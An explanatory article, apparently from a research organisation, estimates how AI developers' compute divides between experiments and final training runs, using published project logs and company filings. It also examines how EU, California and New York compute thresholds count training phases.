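The development totals combine both model sizes and both versions, Think and Instruct. For the larger model, the final post-training of Think used 17 times as much energy as that of Instruct, but the ratio for development could be higher or lower. Some experiments helped with both versions, so dividing the development compute between them would require a rule for allocating the shared experiments.

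The GPUs drew about 580 watts each on average during development and about 630 in the final runs, so development made up 82.2% of the GPU hours but 80.9% of the energy. This suggests that the GPUs were fairly busy during development, but power is a poor guide to how much useful arithmetic they did. The machines that generated answers for reinforcement learning drew about 600 watts at an estimated utilisation of only 0.5%. The development share in FLOP therefore remains unknown.

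## What AI companies spend on experiments and on final training runs

Commercial developers rarely publish training logs like those behind the Moshi and Olmo 3 studies, but outsiders can estimate how a company divides its compute if they know what it spends in total on research and development (R&D) and can work out what its final runs would have cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did this for OpenAI and for two smaller developers in China, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

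### Estimating the split without logs

The method has five steps:

1. Find out what the company spent on R&D compute. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed this in their listing documents. For OpenAI, the amounts come from press reports about documents that the company shared with investors.
2. List the models that belong to that spending. A company pays for training some months before it releases a model, so Denain and Wu shift the release window by one quarter. They compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in calendar year 2025.
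3. Estimate the FLOP of each model's final run, including post-training. If several models share a base model, count the base only once.
4. Convert the FLOP into money.
5. Divide the total by the R&D compute bill.

The fourth step uses this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume H800 GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. They set utilisation at 15 to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and the price at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They then simulate 50,000 combinations of values to show how uncertain the result is. Each draw applies the same utilisation and price to every model, because market conditions affect them all. Drawing these values separately for each model would let errors cancel out and make the result look too precise.

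Olmo 3's larger model is a good test of the formula because its developers published both its FLOP and its GPU-hours. Pre-training took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 25% utilisation, that should take 1.19 million GPU-hours, 13% more than the 1.05 million in the logs. At $2 per hour, the estimated cost is $2.4 million, but the most favourable values in both ranges give $1.3 million and the least favourable give $6 million. A cost estimate can be off by a factor of two or more even when the FLOP count is right.

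The cost estimate also depends on how compute is priced. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that costs based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as costs based on hardware depreciation and energy. Rental prices suit this method because payments to outside compute providers make up most or all of the R&D bill at each of the three companies.

### Results for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

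The last two columns of the table follow from the published shares and totals. The multiplier here is a ratio of a whole company's spending, while the Moshi and Olmo 3 multipliers are each a ratio of one project's GPU-hours.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Cost of final runs | Development multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10 |
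| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8 |

All three companies spent more than three quarters of the money on experiments, synthetic data, basic research, unreleased models and other work outside final training runs.

Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use GPUs less efficiently, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, then the final runs' 9.6% of the spending would have bought 17.5% of the FLOP. The gap would be smaller for a company whose final runs include a lot of reinforcement learning, which also has low utilisation.

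### How uncertain the shares are

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is partly a guess. Epoch AI, which published the original estimate, started from reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute in 2024. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it put the research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If it was three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The reports also date from September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

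GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI knew more about the model's cluster than about its training FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the run and the rental price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values near the middle of each range give about $390 million. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion, or 24% of the R&D bill, though both extremes are unlikely. The ranges for some other models are even wider. For the video model Sora Turbo, the high FLOP estimate is 100 times the low one.

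MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, and the final runs of its other models come to about $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02 back at the low estimate of $5 million would raise the share to 16%, and using the high estimate of $51 million would raise it to 48%.

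The 12.2% figure understates the share of final runs for MiniMax's other models, because the R&D bill still includes the experiments for Hailuo. The Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If they also used 32.7% of its R&D compute, final runs would account for about 18% of the rest.

The Chinese companies' totals also have problems. In a separate comparison of company spending, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, but Denain and Wu's $141 million is supposed to cover those nine months and the quarter before. If the nine-month figure is right and the earlier quarter cost another $30 million, MiniMax's share would be 18.5%.

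For Z.ai, the same comparison lists $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. Either the two analyses define R&D compute differently, or spending rose so fast that shifting the window by a quarter could change the result substantially. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns, so its true final-run share may be lower than 12.3%.

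Denain and Wu give two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Olmo 3's utilisation, about 1.4%, is more consistent with the lower range. The published shares are probably based on that range too, since the appendix describes the simulation in more detail. How much the choice of range matters depends on how much reinforcement learning the models had. If it made up 5% of their FLOP, switching from the middle of the lower range to the middle of the higher one would cut the estimated cost of the final runs by about a fifth, and Z.ai's share would be 10%.

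None of these corrections alone would make final training runs account for most of the R&D spending at any of the three companies, but they are large enough to change how the companies rank.

### Whether followers need fewer experiments

Denain and Wu use the same figures to test the hypothesis that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments, so final runs take a larger share of their R&D compute. A company at the frontier has many plausible research directions and must pay for experiments to find out which ones work at scale. A company further behind can learn from publications and rumours, train on a leading model's answers, or study the model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps it focus. In the extreme case, such a company could have matched OpenAI's 2024 models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion.

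MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the prediction. MiniMax may also have learned a lot from a competitor. Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, but its share was close to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which is some evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers too. Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

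Three data points are too few to test the hypothesis. Even if distance from the frontier made no difference, OpenAI would have a one-in-three chance of having the lowest share. MiniMax's higher share comes mostly from Hailuo 02, and without the video models it is almost the same as Z.ai's. The companies also differ in other ways that could affect the result. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and had a different range of products, and its figures cover an earlier period.

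Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample. Its developers could copy much from stronger models and trained it on those models' answers, yet the final runs took only 18% of the GPU-hours. The final-run share for Moshi was under 4%, but Moshi was a new kind of model with few predecessors to learn from. How much a team can borrow from earlier models may matter more than how far behind it is. A better test would compare many companies over the same period, or follow one company as it catches up.

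### Why an earlier estimate was lower

In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated with 90% confidence that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run, so the final run would account for 25 to 83% of the total. The researchers based this range on evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B (a language model from Meta), BLOOM and Meta's general AI infrastructure. They applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

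All three company multipliers are above that range, although MiniMax's, at 4.4, is only slightly above it. One reason is that the 2024 estimate covers the development of a single model, while a company's R&D spending also includes basic research and abandoned projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo 3, a single project, had a multiplier of 5.6.

The older estimate is also based on models released between 2020 and 2022, whose developers put most of their work into pre-training and had fewer later stages to test. Some of the records were incomplete, including those for BLOOM, so its multiplier of 3.2 may be too low.

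Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI had spent the same $480 million on final runs in both years, their share of R&D compute spending would have fallen to about 5% and the multiplier would have risen to 19.

Large final runs also give companies a reason to experiment more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to get the algorithm right before paying for a large run. A $5 million experiment is easier to justify if it might prevent a mistake in a $400 million run.

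### Anthropic's filing and the Chip Users data

Denain and Wu expected further stock-market listings to provide more data. Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

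That seems to be a shift towards R&D. Epoch AI's comparison of company spending puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, for serving customers. But those figures come from press reports and a projected profit margin, so the categories may not match the filing's.

The total is also growing quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the second quarter of 2026, compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, lists $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

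Downing reports a split between R&D and serving customers, but not between final runs and experiments. An official R&D figure would still improve the estimate of total R&D spending, but the cost of final runs is harder to estimate for Anthropic than for MiniMax or Z.ai, which publish most of their models. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its Claude models or how many tokens it trains them on, so outsiders can't calculate their training FLOP with any precision. If its final runs took the same share of R&D spending as those of the other three companies, they would have cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion in 2025, but the reported figures don't confirm this.

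Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, measured as the number of H100s that could do the same work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s (90% range: 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic had about 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Each total includes capacity used for research, training and serving customers.

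Epoch AI adds that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, while R&D took a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI gives no new estimate for final training runs and refers to its earlier work on 2024.

Comparing companies by spending can mislead, because the same spending on experiments could buy very different amounts of compute at two companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025 but had about 68% as much capacity by the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for computing power because it uses many Google and Amazon chips.

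Capacity is also a poor guide to the size of final runs. Even 100,000 H100s, the high estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster, would be less than 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. To separate final runs from experiments, outsiders would also need to know how many chips each final run used and for how long.

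## How to compare two development workflows by phase

Company accounts show how much a developer spends on experiments, but not which stage of the work those experiments served. Records of individual projects show the stage, so they allow a closer comparison. Their published percentages still can't be compared directly, because each team defined its own phases and decided what to count as part of the project. The procedure below adjusts for these differences between two projects.

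1. Fix the boundary. State what the project had to produce, when it started and ended, and which clusters count. Then treat data generation, evaluation, earlier models and borrowed components in the same way for both projects.
2. Choose the unit. GPU-hours work well if both teams used the same chip. Otherwise, convert the hours or compare FLOP.
3. Sort the runs into common phases. If one team used finer labels than the other, merge them until they match.
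4. Within each phase, separate the final runs from development.
5. Compare each phase's share of the compute, the development multipliers and the distribution of run sizes.

The distribution of run sizes matters because very different workflows can have the same average. If a team trains 1,000 models at an average of 840 GPU-hours, all the runs may be about that size, or 990 may use 100 GPU-hours each and the other ten about 74,000 each. In the second case, the team could save a lot of compute by watching the ten large runs closely, while in the first it would have to change how it plans all its experiments.

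### Moshi and Olmo 3 on common terms

López-Rauhut and colleagues measured Moshi's environmental impact with a life-cycle assessment, a method that starts by defining what the project has to deliver. Moshi's project had to deliver one publicly released speech model with a delay of 200 milliseconds. The Olmo 3 project delivered four models, a Think and an Instruct version in each of two sizes. Both projects' compute totals include failed runs and ablations but exclude the generation of synthetic data. Both teams trained on H100s, so their compute can be compared in GPU-hours.

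Comparing the phases takes more work because the two sources classify experiments differently. Kyutai's logs have a separate experimentation phase, while Morrison and colleagues assign each Olmo 3 experiment to the stage it served. Pre-training is listed as 35% of the compute for Moshi and 49% for Olmo 3, but we can't conclude from these figures that it mattered less for Moshi. The 35% covers only the main speech model and leaves out the exploratory runs and the text backbone.

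Merging the labels solves most of this problem. For Moshi, the base model then includes the backbone, experimentation and the main model's pre-training. For Olmo 3, it includes pre-training, mid-training and data mixing. Several Moshi figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | Moshi | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total H100-hours | 3.26 million | 8.34 million |
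| Base model's share | 74% | 79% |
| Later stages' share | 16%, including the tokenizer | 21% |
| Failed runs outside any phase | 10% | none |
| Multiplier, base model | 21 | 4.9 |
| Multiplier, later stages | 70 | 12.9 |
| Multiplier, whole project | 26 | 5.6 |
| Average run | 790 GPU-hours, without the backbone | no run count published |

If Moshi's failed runs were spread evenly over the phases, the base model's share would rise to 82%. The two projects therefore divided their compute between the base model and later stages in similar proportions. Moshi's multipliers, however, are four to six times as high as the other project's in both groups of stages, so no single phase accounts for the gap.

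Even with complete logs, classifying some runs requires judgement. For example, a run might count as either tuning or an ablation. This choice affects the breakdown by purpose but not the multiplier, because both count as development.

Run sizes can't be compared for Olmo 3. The closest substitute is the institute's earlier record of 813 development runs, which averaged 840 GPU-hours each, slightly more than the average for Moshi's runs. That record has only totals for each model size, so it doesn't show whether a few of the runs were very large, as some of Moshi's were.

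### Whether novelty explains the gap

Kyutai's text backbone has a multiplier of about 6.5, much closer to Olmo 3's 5.6 than to the roughly 40 for Moshi's main speech model. This supports the idea that novelty is one cause of Moshi's high multiplier. López-Rauhut and colleagues explain that language-model developers can use established scaling laws to test ideas on small models, while Kyutai had to do more of its speech research at scale. They also offer two other explanations: Kyutai was a new laboratory, so its records include exploratory work that an older institute would have done in previous projects, and its logs include debugging and other work that earlier studies often left out.

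The size of the final runs is a further possible cause. The multiplier depends on a simple ratio:

multiplier = 1 + development compute ÷ final-run compute

Moshi's development took about 358 GPU-years, less than half of Olmo 3's 782. Moshi's multiplier is still higher because its final runs took only 14 GPU-years, compared with 170 for Olmo 3. The final runs for Olmo 3's seven-billion-parameter models took about 261,000 GPU-hours, or 30 GPU-years. If the Allen Institute had released only those models and development had taken the same compute, the multiplier would have been 27, about the same as Moshi's. That is an upper estimate, since some of the experiments served only the larger model. Even so, Olmo 3's larger final runs could explain much of the gap between the two multipliers, whatever the effect of novelty.

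The comparison within Moshi is better evidence because the same laboratory built the backbone and the main speech model, and their final runs were of similar size. Developing the speech model took about five times as much compute as developing the backbone.

That also weakens the explanation that Kyutai needed more experiments because it was a new laboratory. If new laboratories always needed far more experiments, the backbone should have needed them too. Kyutai's newness could still matter when the type of model is also new, because a new team can copy published recipes for a text model but not for a new kind of speech model.

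Including the Allen Institute's earlier work doesn't close the gap either. Its previous generation of models took 1.65 million GPU-hours, including 680,000 for development. Adding those development hours to Olmo 3 raises the multiplier from 5.6 to 6.1, and adding all 1.65 million raises it to 6.7. Neither figure accounts for what the institute learned from other developers' models.

Fuller logs are harder to rule out as a reason for the speech model's higher multiplier. Kyutai supplied only total figures for the backbone, while the speech model's figures come from records of individual runs, so the backbone's total could be missing some small or failed jobs. But for the backbone's multiplier to reach 40, its development and training would have had to take about 320 GPU-years instead of 52, so Kyutai would have had to overlook more than four fifths of the work. Moshi's multiplier would still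 be about 20 if its total excluded every failed run, debugging job, ablation and safety analysis.

Novelty is therefore the most likely reason for the difference between Moshi's speech and text models. Moshi's tokenizer doesn't fit this explanation, because it is a more standard component but has a multiplier of around 100. It is much less certain how much novelty contributes to the gap between Moshi and Olmo 3.

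### The same study, from 33% to 70%

In 2025, Morrison and colleagues put development of the earlier OLMo models at about 50% of training, or a third of the two combined. The table shows how the result changes with the unit, the denominator and the definition of a final run.

| Basis | Development | Final training | Development ÷ training | Development ÷ total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
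| Energy (MWh) | 459 | 913 | 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 159 | 312 | 51% | 34% | 1.5 |
| GPU-hours | 680,000 | 970,000 | 70% | 41% | 1.7 |
| Energy, with unreleased models as development | 543 | 829 | 66% | 40% | 1.7 |

The last row covers six models of 20 million to 7 billion parameters that the institute trained for internal experiments. The study groups them with the final training runs, but their 84 megawatt-hours count as development because the models were never released.

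The GPU-hour figures probably leave out part of the training. Dividing 913 megawatt-hours by 970,000 GPU-hours gives an average of 941 watts per GPU, but an H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the data centre's 20% overhead. One of the models was trained on LUMI, a separate supercomputer, and used 149 megawatt-hours. Excluding that model lowers the average to 788 watts, which is below the 840-watt maximum, and raises development's share of the energy to 38%. The 41% may therefore be a few points too high.

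Morrison and colleagues later treated the 50% as a share of the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), a study of published models' training footprints, does the same, citing the figure as evidence that development runs can account for "at least half of the total footprint".

The slip makes the growth in experimentation look smaller than it was. The 2026 paper describes the rise from about 50% to 82.2% as an increase of roughly 65%. But 82.2% is development's share of GPU-hours, which started at 41%, so the share doubled. Its share of energy rose about 2.4-fold, from 33% to 80.9%. The multiplier grew even more, from 1.7 to 5.6 in GPU-hours and from 1.5 to 5.2 in energy.

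Multipliers also show differences between projects more clearly than shares do when development uses most of the compute. If development's share rises from 90% to 95%, the multiplier doubles from 10 to 20.

### BLOOM's 31%

BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built in the year-long BigScience workshop, shows how mixed hardware can distort a comparison. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports a total of 3.46 million GPU-hours. The final run took 1.08 million of those, or 31%, which gives a multiplier of 3.2. The count covers only the workshop's experiments on Jean Zay, the French public cluster that hosted the final run.

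The total combines about 2.2 million hours on V100 GPUs, an older chip, with 1.24 million on A100s, the only chip used in the final run. Weighting the hours by each chip's rated power raises the final run's share to 37%, the same as its share of emissions in *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model itself.

Peak speed makes a larger difference. hpc-notes' *Technical information about the MI250x GPU* lists 125 trillion operations per second for a V100 and 312 trillion for an A100 in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. At those rates, the V100 hours equal about 880,000 A100-hours. The total falls to 2.12 million, the final run's share rises to 51%, and the multiplier falls to 2.0. This conversion assumes that both chips reached the same utilisation. If the V100s ran many small experiments, their utilisation was probably lower, and the final run would have done more than 51% of the useful arithmetic.

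BLOOM also makes it harder to define a final run. The workshop released some of its intermediate models, including one with about a billion parameters. Experiments with models of that size took 14% of the energy. Counting all of them as final runs would raise the share of energy used by final runs from 37% to 51%, though some of them presumably didn't lead to a released model.

So BLOOM's 31% isn't directly comparable with Moshi's 4%. BLOOM's final share is higher than Moshi's on all of these bases, but the ratio ranges from about 8 to 13, not counting experiments on other clusters.

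### Which compute belongs to the project

Olmo 3's multiplier also depends on whether it includes synthetic data generation. The team used 4.87 million AMD MI250X hours to generate this data, counting each of the chip's two processor dies separately. The Frontier supercomputer's software also presents the dies separately, according to Abraham's *Frontier Architecture Overview*.

A die's 16-bit peak is 191.5 trillion operations per second, about 19% of an H100's 989.4 trillion:

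4,866,064 × 191.5 ÷ 989.4 ≈ 942,000 H100-hours

Misreading either chip's listed speed would change this result by a factor of two. AMD (2021) lists 383 trillion operations per second for the whole module, which contains two dies. NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion for the H100, but that speed applies only when half of the values in a matrix are zero and the chip skips them, which isn't the case in ordinary training.

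The generated data could count as either development or part of the final runs. The released models were trained on it, which is a reason to group it with the final runs. But the team used some of it only to choose prompts, and discarded many of the answers. The next table shows both options, along with the effect of counting the previous generation of models.

| What the count includes | Total H100-hours | Final H100-hours | Multiplier |
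|---|---|---|---|
| Published training and development only | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 5.6 |
| Synthetic data as development | 9.28 million | 1.49 million | 6.2 |
| Synthetic data as part of the final runs | 9.28 million | 2.43 million | 3.8 |
| AMD hours as development, without conversion | 13.20 million | 1.49 million | 8.9 |
| Earlier OLMo development | 9.02 million | 1.49 million | 6.1 |
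| All compute for the earlier OLMo models | 9.99 million | 1.49 million | 6.7 |

Peak speed is an imperfect basis for the conversion, because GPUs that generate text spend much of their time moving data. Converting by power instead would count a die-hour as a third of an H100-hour and, if synthetic data counts as development, raise the multiplier from 6.2 to 6.7. Olmo 3's multiplier stays far below Moshi's 26 either way, but these choices could easily reverse the order of two projects with multipliers of 5 and 6.

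Comparing variants of one model also requires choosing how to allocate the compute they share. The larger Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models share a base that took 1,120,912 GPU-hours in final runs. The table shows three ways to allocate those hours.

| Rule | Think | Instruct | Think ÷ Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the shared base | 96,561 | 7,128 | 13.5 |
| Give each variant half of the base | 657,017 | 567,584 | 1.16 |
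| Give each variant the whole base | 1,217,473 | 1,128,040 | 1.08 |

Leaving out the base model's compute shows how much compute a team needs to add a variant to a model it already has. Including all of the base's compute shows how much the team would need to build that variant alone, but adding the two variants' totals would then count the base twice. Splitting the base's compute equally between the variants keeps the sum correct, but Think's total would fall if the team later made a third variant from the same base.

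Song and colleagues show their results under both the first and last rules. Their models all start with pre-training on the same 20 billion tokens. One graph plots performance against all training compute, and another plots it against the compute left after subtracting this shared pre-training, calculated as 6 × parameters × pre-training tokens.

The same question applies to Moshi's backbone, which Kyutai trained itself but could have replaced with an open text model. Without the compute for training the backbone, Moshi's total would fall from 372 to about 320 GPU-years, and its final runs from 14 to about 6. The multiplier would double, from 26 to about 52, even though the project had used less compute.

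### What a high multiplier does not show

As the backbone example suggests, a high multiplier is not a sign of waste. Only about 10% of Moshi's compute went to failed runs, while design and tuning took 71%. Some of that tuning may have been unnecessary, but the multiplier can't show which experiments were useful, because a test raises it whether the team learns to abandon a bad design or learns nothing.

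Wasteful final runs lower the multiplier. If slow software had doubled the GPU-hours of Olmo 3's final runs and development had stayed the same, the multiplier would have fallen from 5.6 to 3.3. Making the final runs faster would raise it. A reader needs utilisation figures for both development and final runs to judge efficiency.

The multiplier also does not measure model quality. Extra experiments may be why a modest final run produced a good model. López-Rauhut and colleagues suggest judging performance against the whole computational budget, including hyperparameter search. A fair comparison of two models that do the same task would use their total compute and their scores. Moshi and Olmo 3 do different tasks, so even that comparison would not show which team used its compute better.

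Finally, a project's experiments can benefit other projects. Kyutai can build on Moshi's experiments in its next speech model, and so can other teams that read the paper. Those later projects may have lower multipliers partly because Moshi's was high.

### What developers should report at a minimum

Morrison and colleagues recommend reporting the costs of every stage, including development, even if only as a simple multiplier. A bare multiplier would be better than nothing, but it needs a stated boundary and unit, because the same Olmo 3 records can give anything from 3.8 to 8.9 depending on those choices.

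Existing checklists cover some of the information needed for this comparison. *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) includes a completed checklist whose guidelines call for the compute used by each run, the total, and whether the full project took more compute than the reported experiments. The researchers answered yes when asked whether they had provided sufficient information, and reported 1,872 H100-hours for training and 50,595 CPU-hours for generating the dataset. Their answer doesn't mention preliminary or failed experiments.

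*A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models trained on brain scans, states its units more clearly. It reports about 10,347 GPU-hours, broken down by stage and GPU type, and keeps them separate from the FLOP estimates it uses to compare models. The total includes about 170 GPU-hours for experiments outside the main analysis, but the paper doesn't separate development from final runs.

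For a comparison by phase, a developer should publish at least the following:

1. The project's dates, clusters and released models, with a list of borrowed models and earlier work that the total leaves out.
2. GPU-hours for each phase and type of chip, with final runs and development in separate columns.
3. The parameters and tokens of each final run, including active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model, so that readers can calculate the FLOP.
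4. Compute for synthetic data, or the number of tokens if an outside company's model generated them.
5. The number of runs in each phase and the GPU-hours they used, grouped by run size, with failed runs marked.

Reports should give absolute figures before percentages so that readers can choose their own denominator. Most of this information is already in a cluster's job records, but someone has to label each run with its purpose, preferably at launch while that is still clear. A developer that considers its run sizes confidential could still publish the totals. For Olmo 3, the totals were 1,485,329 H100-hours for final runs and 6,849,711 for development. These figures exclude all work on earlier OLMo models and the 4,866,064 MI250X die-hours used for synthetic data.

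## Which phases count towards compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safeguards, so they have to define which phases count. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶. If a model is close to a threshold, its developer's duties may depend on whether the compute used for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic data must be counted along with the pre-training run.

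### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for all *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with *systemic risk*. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

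The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that developers should generally include in that total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Work | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and all later training that updates the parameters | yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | yes |
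| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | no |
| Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model | no |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training a reward model | no |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | no |

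Reinforcement learning counts because it updates the parameters. Rollouts aren't on the Commission's list, but they are a kind of private synthetic data, so developers should presumably count the compute used to generate all of them, including those they discard.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. It uses this narrower definition for a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. Under this definition, a developer could probably leave out the compute for generating rollouts, which made up 89% of the FLOP in the agent experiment described earlier.

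Leaving out experiments removes most of the compute in a project like Olmo 3, where development took 82% of the GPU-hours. The Commission excludes them because they improve the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This distinction is less clear if an AI agent runs the experiments and uses the results to choose the next training recipe, because humans are then no longer the only ones learning from them.

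The exclusion for teacher models could also leave a large part of a model's training out of its compute total. For example, unless the distillation started from the agent expert's parameters, the total for Reflection AI's Beam could leave out that expert's training, which probably used more GPU-hours than pre-training.

Which phases count matters most for a model near the threshold. Pre-training the largest DeepSeek-V4 model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six, 3% below the 10²⁵ threshold. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, reinforcement learning on about 760 billion tokens would push the total over the threshold. That is about 52 million rollouts of the average length given for Olmo 3. Beam's training produced more than 100 million rollouts.

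Estimates this close to the threshold are also uncertain. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so if a developer reports 9.7 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. Developers have to make their first estimate before the main pre-training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking compute, because any later training counts towards the same model's total.

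The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that a May 2026 amendment postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which have separate rules.

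The threshold may need updating. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. In a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had already proposed reviewing the thresholds regularly (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*).

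### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually doesn't take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission considers the company a provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

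The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. If both stages update all the parameters, the model's size cancels out and the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a company would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold, compared with the 30 million used in the earlier section's fine-tuning example.

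If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties, such as documentation and summarising training data, apply only to the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet the stricter requirements.

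When the Commission wrote the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to meet the one-third threshold. Cursor's Composer 2 probably would, because Cursor's own training reportedly used about three times as much compute as training the base model, Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the threshold.

Composer 2 might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, developers should include the compute used to train any parameters they start from, so Composer 2's total would be about four times that of its base model, Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so the combined total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 was trained on only about 13 trillion tokens.

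### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*. These are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

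Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A university or small company could therefore cross the compute threshold and still avoid most of these duties.

New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators dropped an earlier cost threshold and a separate test for distilled models. Cooley also notes that post-training can take a model over 10²⁶ even if its pre-training did not.

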